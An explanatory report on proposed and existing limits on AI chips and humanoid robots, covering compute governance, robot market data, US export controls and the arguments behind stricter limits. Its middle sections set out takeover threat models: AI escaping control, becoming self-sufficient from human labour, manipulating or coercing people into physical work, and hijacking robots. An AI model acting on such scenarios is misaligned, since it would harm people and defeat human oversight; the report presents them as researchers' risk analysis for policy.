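# International limits on advanced robots and AI chips

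## What makes AI chips and robots possible to regulate?

International limits on AI chips and advanced robots restrict how many of these machines companies may make, where they may send them and what the owners may do with them. A few are already in force. The United States requires licences for exports of its most powerful AI chips to certain countries. In July 2026 its telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, announced a ban on new imports of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stricter limits, including treaties that would cap production worldwide. Whether any of these limits can work depends partly on physical and commercial facts that differ a good deal between chips and robots, such as how big the machines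 are, how they are counted and how many firms can make them.

### Chips, data centres and units

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Training means adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. It consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip can do vast numbers of them at once. The best-known AI chip is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explains that developers use the chips to do research, train models and run finished models for customers.

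The largest models need thousands of chips working as one machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Nvidia sells these chips in servers of eight, and each server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Operators house such clusters in data centres that can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars.

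Two measures of computing power, or "compute", are easy to confuse. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second. Nvidia rates the H100 chip at about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so 20,000 of them have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Training runs reach only part of the peak. If a run on that cluster averaged 40% of it for 90 days, it would total about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

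US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), the peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same either way.

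Another unit, the H100-equivalent, measures different chips on one scale. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because chips have different strengths, as Epoch AI warns, and two with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory or networking. The H100 now serves more as a unit of comparison than as a leading product. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

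### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Making advanced chips depends on machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is short enough to draw very fine features. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the AI chips produced with them and almost all advanced logic chips (which do arithmetic rather than store data). Nvidia owns no chip factory and, like most of its rivals, sends its designs to TSMC.

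Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory right beside its processor so that the processor doesn't have to wait for data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron make this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, using a process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work). The packaged chips go to companies that assemble servers, and then to data centres, where installation can take weeks or months.

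Chip design is a weaker bottleneck than lithography, fabrication, packaging and memory, which are concentrated in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%, but that figure excludes other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. China is missing from the list of countries, although Huawei sells AI chips of its own. Sastry and colleagues also note an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without ASML's EUV lithography machines, though significantly less efficiently. A country cut off from ASML can therefore probably still make AI chips, but fewer of them and at a higher price.

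Ownership of AI chips is heavily concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The version of Epoch's chip count that Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026 came to 20.2 million. Epoch attributed 15.7 million of those chips to named companies and 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and owners Epoch could not identify.

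These figures are good enough to describe the industry, but they fall far short of a register of individual chips. Epoch works from chip sellers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' estimates of who bought what, and nobody tracked each of the 15.7 million chips to its location. The estimates of Chinese holdings leave out smuggled chips, and the totals leave out unsold stock. The figures also cover who owns the chips but not where they are. Epoch's separate survey of data centres, which looked only for large sites, had located the buildings that hold about 15% of the 20.2 million.

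### Four properties of compute

The case for regulating AI through its hardware rests largely on a comparison by Sastry and colleagues (2024) of the inputs to AI development: data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. They argued that compute is the easiest to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms supply it. They rated compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any.

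Large data centres are detectable because of their size and electricity use. A 25-megawatt building with industrial cooling is hard to hide from a satellite or a power company. Smaller sites are much easier to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a builder could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that developers might learn to spread one training run over many sites. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are computing.

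A good is excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it. Chips are excludable because the holder can always cut the power or the network connection. A chip also has a finite capacity, so two users cannot both have all of it, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at the same time. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But a government can exclude a chip's users only through its holder, and it loses that power once the chip reaches someone outside its jurisdiction. Running a single copy of a trained model also takes far less hardware than training it did, so withholding chips is a better way to limit who builds the most capable models than to limit who uses them afterwards.

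Quantifiability looks like the safest of the four properties, since anyone can count chips and look up their specifications. Regulators can still measure compute about as well as they could in 2024, but they would have to keep revising any threshold they set. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a limit fixed in FLOP permits more capable models every year even if everyone obeys it.

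The supply of AI chips is still concentrated. Two years after Sastry and colleagues wrote, Koopmanschap and Barten found that ASML was still the only supplier of EUV lithography machines and that TSMC still dominated fabrication and packaging. They judge that nobody could currently build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. A treaty on chips would probably rely more on this concentration than on the other three properties.

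### What counts as a robot

Robots have no unit of measurement like the FLOP, and people do not fully agree on what counts as a robot. The International Organization for Standardization's standard 8373, whose edition in force is ISO (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means moved by motors or similar devices. "Autonomy" means the ability to carry out a task based on the machine's own state and sensor readings, without a person stepping in. A draft revision, ISO (2025), keeps this wording and classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. Two machines with identical limbs could therefore be classified differently because of their software.

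Drones are the largest point of disagreement. The ISO draft lists wheeled, legged and tracked types of mobile robot but no flying type. *RFI Response*, a submission to the US Commerce Department by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that the International Federation of Robotics, the main source of industry statistics, excludes drones and self-driving cars. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* counts both as robots, along with remotely operated surgical instruments. If a treaty limited "robots" without defining them, its parties would argue over whether it covered most of the machines now used to fight in Ukraine.

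Most robots at work today are industrial arms. They weld, lift or sort, and are usually bolted down inside a fenced cell. A small change in their surroundings can ruin the job. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* put the number installed worldwide at over four million in early 2025. Four firms (ABB, FANUC, Yaskawa and KUKA) hold an estimated 75% of that market. Four-legged robots walk over rough ground and mostly do inspection work. Humanoids have a head, arms and usually legs, and their makers want them to do many different jobs in places designed for people. One Chinese company, DJI, has over 80% of the commercial drone market.

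Humanoids worry regulators more than any other type of robot, but few have been made so far. China made 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90% of the world total, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Other estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments that year range from about 15,000, from the research firm Omdia, to about 18,000, from its competitor IDC, as reported by CGTN (2026). According to Omdia, the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI in the United States shipped a few hundred or fewer. Analysts put the Chinese share of the market at roughly 85%.

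Sales have since risen fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and forecast over 50,000 for the year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the firm's running total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, and that most of the latest growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

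### Robots against the same four properties

A robot is much harder to detect than a data centre. By CSET's figures, a typical humanoid carries a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, which a single eight-chip H100 server would drain in well under half an hour. The robot fits in a van and charges from an ordinary socket, so satellites won't pick it out. Regulators have the best chance of seeing one when it leaves the factory or crosses a border, but border records still lack detail. Customs figures published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) show that China exported 11.32 billion yuan of separately listed robot products to 148 countries and regions in the first quarter of 2026. Cleaning robots made up 68.5% of that and industrial robots most of the rest, leaving about 0.4 billion yuan for all other listed types combined.

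Robots are about as excludable as chips. A robot can be in only one place at a time, and its owner can lock it up. Some makers rent out their robots, which lets them take one back from a customer who misuses it. Once a customer buys a humanoid, the maker's control over it depends on whether it still needs the maker's software or servers. Humanoids have powerful onboard computers, so they can do many tasks without an outside connection.

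Published counts of humanoid robots differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports three for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint counted 22,000 humanoids and another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Galbot, third in Counterpoint's ranking of humanoid makers, launched a model in January that has two arms on a wheeled base, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is a humanoid.

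A treaty could remove much of this confusion by fixing the definition and requiring makers to report their output. Agreeing on how to measure what a robot can do would be harder. An AI chip can be rated by its TPP, but no formula combines a robot's payload, top speed, number of joints and degree of autonomy into a single measure. The ISO draft suggests judging autonomy by the quality of a robot's decisions and its independence from people, but it cites existing metrics only for medical equipment. Under a cap on numbers, a toy-sized entertainment robot and a warehouse robot would therefore each count as one. This matters because performance, research and the collection of training data still accounted for more than 60% of the humanoids that Counterpoint counted.

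A few companies make most humanoid robots, much as in chipmaking, but that is because the robot industry is young. AgiBot and Unitree together made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. CSET cites a list of at least 38 companies with humanoids in development, nearly all of them newcomers of the past five to ten years, and no bottleneck comparable to chipmaking's EUV machines keeps more from entering. Some parts come from very few suppliers. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan, for example, has 80% of the market for the type of precision gear it makes. But such suppliers also sell to carmakers and aerospace firms, so a limit on gears would affect many products besides robots. Many robot makers use standard batteries, cameras and microcontrollers.

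Humanoid robot production is concentrated in China. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives Smart Analytics' figure for the first half of 2026. At least for now, China could limit the world's supply of humanoids almost by itself, and no group of countries could do so without it. The situation is nearly reversed for AI chips, because the main bottlenecks are in the United States and countries friendly to it. An agreement covering both would give each side some control over what the other wants, which could make them more willing to sign or more mistrustful.

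### Making, distributing and using

Rules can restrict the production, distribution or use of AI chips and robots. Limiting production suits AI chips well because inspectors would need access to only a small number of factories, although the governments that host those factories would have to agree. A similar limit on humanoid robots would have to cover dozens of firms, most of them Chinese, and any new ones that enter the market.

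Limits on distribution include export licences, import bans and registers of owners. A large part of their appeal is that they need no foreign government's consent, but they work only at the points of sale and borders that a government controls. The American robot ban, for example, keeps new foreign humanoids out of the United States but does not limit how many China builds for buyers elsewhere.

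Rules on use address the feared harms most directly, but they also require regulators to know the most. For chips, regulators must know what a data centre is computing, and the chips' owner is often not their user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, so a limit on ownership would apply first to the cloud companies and affect the developers only through their rental contracts. A limit on training runs would apply to the developers directly, but regulators would then depend on reports from the developers or their cloud providers, or on monitoring inside the data centre. For robots, a rule on use can name places and tasks, such as schools or police work. Bystanders can often see a breach of such a rule, but they cannot see a software change, which may turn a robot shop assistant into a guard without any change to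 its hardware.

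## Why do some people want limits on both chips and robots?

People who want strict limits on hardware worry mostly about machines that don't exist yet. They expect AI to match people at all intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and robots to let it do physical work too. Chip supply affects how many AI systems can run at once, and robot supply affects what physical work those systems can do without people. They fear that such AI could escape human control, that attackers could hijack large numbers of robots, that robots could build more robots faster than governments can react, and that whoever owned the machines would no longer need anyone else.

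China's humanoid robot makers depend on Nvidia's AI chips and software, according to MERICS, so a limit on chips is to some extent also a limit on robots.

### AI that no longer needs people

If everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop running, because people operate the power plants and repair the data centres. The argument about loss of control starts from this dependence:

1. A future AI system might pursue goals that conflict with people's.
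2. As long as AI needs people to run power plants, mines and chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would destroy itself too.
3. Robots that could do all this work would end the dependence.
4. Therefore governments should limit such robots, and the chips that AI runs on, while AI still needs people.

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, defined the point at which AI would no longer depend on people. Cotra described a "self-sufficient" AI population as AI systems, together with chips, factories, power supplies and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. To keep running, they would have to maintain and replace all their equipment. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. Cotra offers this as a milestone for forecasters,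 and it takes a further argument to conclude that chips and robots should be limited.

That step is weaker than it looks, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. Cotra points out that AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into doing the physical work, and might hold on to power while still relying on human labour. A cap on robots would do little to prevent this, but an AI needs chips to run whether or not it has a body. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AI systems no smarter than people could be dangerous if they outnumbered us and controlled more resources. On this view, the loss-of-control argument supports limits on chips more strongly than limits on robots.

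The urgency of limiting robots depends on how soon AI could become self-sufficient, which Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap comes from disagreement about why today's humanoids are not very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming the software, in which case better software could put the thousands of bodies already being made to work. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and very fine control, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee also points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots,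 which worked well six years ago and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Even with a humanoid prototype as capable as a person, Lee would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots.

They also disagree about know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. Cotra adds that more capable AI could also work things out by trial and error.

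Lee's view would change if humanoids became cheap, numerous and easy to repair sooner than expected, even with poor hands. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that specialised machines were doing 95 to 99% of each job and people were still doing the rest. Cotra would count automation by any kind of machine and also track the quality of robot hands, humanoid production and progress in general-purpose robot software.

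Above all, Cotra wants someone to measure how many people the AI industry needs to keep going, and guesses that it needs tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might need only a small group of coerced or willing helpers. Lee doubts that it will fall so far before robots can do nearly everything, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world's mines, forests and telephone poles. The number of people needed seems a better guide for policy than the date of full self-sufficiency. In another post on Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, full self-sufficiency is only the first stage, at which machines could barely keep production going alone. By the last stage, when removing people would raise output, militaries would be fully automated and a takeover would be trivial.

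### What present robots can do

By Lee's test of numbers, humanoid robots are advancing fast, with shipments in the first nine months of 2026 already more than double the total for 2025. But few of them do useful work. The World of Chinese (2026) reports that most of the humanoids Unitree and AgiBot sold in 2025 went to cultural and entertainment shows. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters report, describes people in headsets at a training centre in southern China guiding humanoids through sorting crates and making coffee. It reports that a novice trainer might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer might need 50.

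*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports the best evidence for Cotra's view, which comes from the American company Figure. Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never been in, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds, and counted only fully completed tasks as successes. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. This large gain from training data suggests that software was holding the robots back. However, they still failed almost half the time, so they are far from being able to run a power plant.

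Newman's *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) also supports Lee's worry about durability. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have packed thousands into a robot fingertip, but none has made sensors that survive heavy use. Newman also warns against judging robots by demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

### Robots under hostile control

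In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker could misuse robots long before AI became self-sufficient. Robots run on software, which attackers can hack, and many robots may share the same flaw, so one successful method could work on all of them. AGI could help attackers find such flaws and then direct the captured machines with little human effort. They conclude that a country full of capable robots might be one software update away from an attack by machines already in its homes, streets and workplaces. The attacker could also be an AI that had escaped control.

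Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible harms by who is behind them:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A sustained campaign | An insurgency using people, AI and robots | General warfare using all three |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
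| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

In their main example of a catastrophe, hijacked machines carry out a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, damaging fuel storage and delaying the emergency services. A million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Recovery might be slow if robots had already replaced many of the workers who knew how to make the repairs.

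Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is. Most of the machines they name in the example are vehicles, drones and locomotives, so a limit on humanoids alone would do little to prevent it. The "millions" of robots also include very different kinds of machines. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers produced about 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones in 2025, but only 81,000 four-legged robots and even fewer humanoids. Vermeer and colleagues themselves say that a hacked vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid.

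The risk would grow if humanoids became common in homes. They would carry cameras and microphones, and Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) points out that makers would need remote access for troubleshooting, which could let an attacker act physically inside the house. A single flaw could also affect a large share of humanoids, since AgiBot and Unitree make most of the world's supply.

The same RAND paper also supports much of the case against special limits. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think that existing security practices for computer-controlled machinery could mitigate the risks "if properly applied". Ordinary product rules could require those practices and make manufacturers liable for lapses. This approach seems good for a robot that lifts boxes in a warehouse, but it works less well when the buyer distrusts the manufacturer,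 because the manufacturer writes the updates that security rules are supposed to protect. Vermeer and colleagues raise this concern about Chinese suppliers. They also make an exception for robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model, suggesting that these be banned or carefully regulated in sensitive settings. For these robots, the chip matters as much as the limbs, since an attacker who has an AGI model has less use for a robot that cannot run it.

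### Robots that build robots

Some researchers expect advanced AI to set off an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. The research group Forethought describes the idea in an essay, *The Industrial Explosion*. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, divides the process into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, "autonomous replicators", which are robots and factories, make more of themselves without human labour. In the third, machines build things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for physical output eventually doubling every week, and how far natural resources would limit it. One reader of the essay compared this growth to that of fruit flies, which can double their biomass in one to three days. Fruit flies show that fast self-copying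 is physically possible, but robots and factories would also need mined materials such as copper.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gives a more cautious estimate for an economy limited to present technology. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Robots and chips are ordinary manufactured goods, so an economy run by them can manufacture its own workers. Today a country gains little from building factories it cannot staff, and Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. With robot workers, the owners could reinvest nearly everything in new machinery, and growth would depend only on how fast the machinery could copy itself.

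To find that speed, Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy described by such tables. With American production methods of 2017, the maximum rate would double the economy roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years once construction delays are included. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. If it doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

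The result survives several changes to the assumptions:

- If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.
- If the economy gave up fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years.
- If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

The last of these is a reply to Lee, who expects the final few per cent of each job to need people for a long time. It works only if people can move to where the remaining tasks are, which Lee doubts.

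The case for limiting both chips and robots assumes the development of AGI, and Binder says current systems are not close to it. In the technical post *AI Industrial Takeoff*, Binder notes that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder responds that they generally avoid the question of how AGI would affect growth by assuming AI will not become that capable.

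Durability also matters. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but only if it works for 1,000 hours at human speed, almost without a break. Lee's example of a bad robot has an elbow motor that wears out every week. Binder finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect growth, so the machines could probably wear out much sooner than planned without slowing growth much, provided they could do the work.

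To estimate how fast the process could begin, Denain and Rivière supposed that demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027 and asked how many humanoids the world could be making per year by the end of 2030. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The tightest bottleneck is precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid in their model needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. They judge an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well.

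Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AGI, which is not far from Denain and Rivière's forecast, especially since Binder counts robots of all kinds. In both forecasts, the change takes years. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build robots, which would speed up production in the later years, so their figures are weak evidence about whether output could keep doubling. The figures do suggest that governments would have a few years' warning. Gears would be a poor target for controls in that time, because making them doesn't require clean rooms or the nanometre precision of chipmaking, and Chinese firms are already adding capacity.

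Binder doubts that governments could stop an industrial explosion even if they had warning. If the United States refused the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both refused, they would still have to keep every other country from building or importing the machines. People who favour a treaty can accept this and say it shows why national rules are not enough.

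### Power and jobs

An automated economy could also concentrate power. A government that needs people to work, pay taxes and fight has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and it loses that reason once machines do the work and the fighting. Binder compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, summarises a similar argument that society looks after people partly because it needs their labour, and that AI gradually removes this need.

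The same could happen between countries. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output, and the leader could turn that output into weapons. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They also consider whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building up industry, even if they lost the race to AGI.

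These fears concern who owns the machines, and a cap on their number may not help. If a treaty let a few governments keep most of the permitted robots and chips, it could create the concentration it was meant to prevent. A country that stopped by itself would only let others take the lead. These fears are therefore a better argument for rules on ownership and distribution, agreed by all the major powers, than for a simple limit on production.

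One argument for limiting both is that AI and robots together would leave displaced workers with no other jobs to move to. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and offices. Someone who loses an office job to AI could perhaps turn to manual work, but not if robots are taking that too. The effects of automation so far have been much milder. *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts American industrial jobs lost to automation at nearly 400,000 over two decades, or about 20,000 a year. In Germany, workers exposed to automation were more likely to stay employed, often in new roles at the same firm, although some of them saw their wages stagnate.

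That record comes from industrial robots that each do a narrow job, so it is weak evidence about a machine that could do most jobs. The production figures are more reassuring about the near future, because billions of people do physical work and making even one billion humanoids would take a century at 10 million a year. Binder thinks factories might even hire more people during the first investment boom. Sudden mass unemployment in manual work would require either the later, self-accelerating growth or robots much more productive than the people they replaced.

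### What limits would cost

Robots capable enough to worry about could also do a great deal of good. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Automated production could reach that level within a decade or so, and the same machines could build houses and hospitals. An effective cap would delay these benefits for everyone, including people who are poor now.

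The nearer-term economic case for more robots is a shortage of workers. CSIS cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that American manufacturers will be short 2.1 million workers by 2030. It also reports that the United States installs only about two-thirds of the robots expected from its wages, while China installs more than twelve times the number expected from its own. CSIS wants a national strategy to catch up, and limits would hinder that.

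Most of this evidence, however, is about industrial robots, which few people regard as a route to losing control of AI. A limit that covered only humanoids and similar general-purpose machines would not apply to welding arms. It would also do little economic harm today, because humanoids are still used mostly for performances such as dancing. The harm would come later, if the machines became useful, and China might lose the most. Its population is ageing and shrinking, and humanoids could one day replace some of the factory workers it is losing.

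## What do the export rules on AI chips forbid?

The strictest rules in force on AI chips are American export controls, which limit where the chips may go and, since November 2026, who may rent them. No government caps the number of AI chips that companies may make. A company must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, before sending a powerful AI chip to certain countries or buyers. BIS considers some applications case by case and normally refuses others, under a "presumption of denial". The rules apply to exports from the United States, to "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country.

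### American law and chips made abroad

Many of the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan never enter the United States, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over them under the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made item comes under American export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. The version for AI chips is in section 734.9(h) of the export regulations, which BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* revised in January 2025.

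Chip factories around the world use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, and chip designers use software from American companies such as Cadence. A chip can therefore fall under American law even if no American company designs, makes, sells or buys it. Anyone who ships such a chip from Taiwan to a restricted buyer in a third country needs a licence from the US government.

Similar rules also cover much more ordinary goods. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and car software that two of its subsidiaries produced in Germany, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The plants used equipment that counted as a product of American technology, and Bosch knew the goods were for the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates. Bosch's small compliance team had not dealt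 with a 2020 addition to the rules.

Moving production abroad does little to avoid the rules either. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million after shifting some assembly and testing to South Korea. BIS treated the resulting products as American, but the company had treated them as foreign goods under the "de minimis" rules, which exempt foreign products with little enough American content.

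The law can also apply to people who had no part in the original sale. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes General Prohibition 10, which bars people from any transaction involving an item if they know, or have reason to know, that someone has broken the rules over it. This can include a company that only maintains the servers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might involve a violation, although Huawei is a Chinese company selling its own product.

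The United States therefore has a near-veto over a trade whose factories are mostly in other countries, and it can set conditions for its approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had accepted security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. The Fudan analysis describes this as the beginning of a system in which other countries can build large data centres only on American terms.

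The veto works only while chipmakers need American technology. The rule would not cover a factory that didn't need that technology, so each use of the rule gives China, and perhaps other countries, another reason to build one. BIS also has no police powers abroad, so it needs local authorities to help trace chips.

### From the first controls to the H200

BIS's controls on AI chips for China date from October 2022. At first they covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). The main limit became a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's 15,800.

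Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) presents the 2023 changes as an effort to close loopholes. The changes also extended the controls beyond China to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to companies based in those countries, wherever the chips were going. For example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore now needed a licence, just as its parent did. The embargoed group, called Country Group D:5, has more than 20 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not in it, so the chip rules name Macau separately.

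In its last week, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. Close allies in the first tier were largely exempt. The second tier covered most of the world, and its applications had a presumption of approval up to a national allowance. For most of these countries the allowance was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Applications from the third tier, which included China and other embargoed countries, faced a presumption of denial. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the rule also controlled exports of "closed" model weights, the internal numbers of a trained model that its developer has not published.

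This rule came closer than any other American rule to an international limit on who may own AI chips, but it never took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. On May 13, after protests from the industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. But BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, so companies were unsure which parts still mattered. Holland & Knight (2026) warned exporters not to treat the policy as a "blanket safe harbor", because they still needed licences to supply companies based in embargoed countries. BIS had given the same reminder in May 2026.

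President Trump meanwhile relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, and AMD its MI325X, to Chinese buyers in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (Pillsbury, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into law on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going from the United States to China or Macau, provided their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

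An applicant must also meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
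- The applicant must list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The volume limit is high. If American customers had received a million H200s, BIS could license half a million for China. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so half a million could do as much arithmetic as 25 clusters of 20,000 H100s each. BIS can still refuse any application, and it expected the change to bring only about 100 more applications a year.

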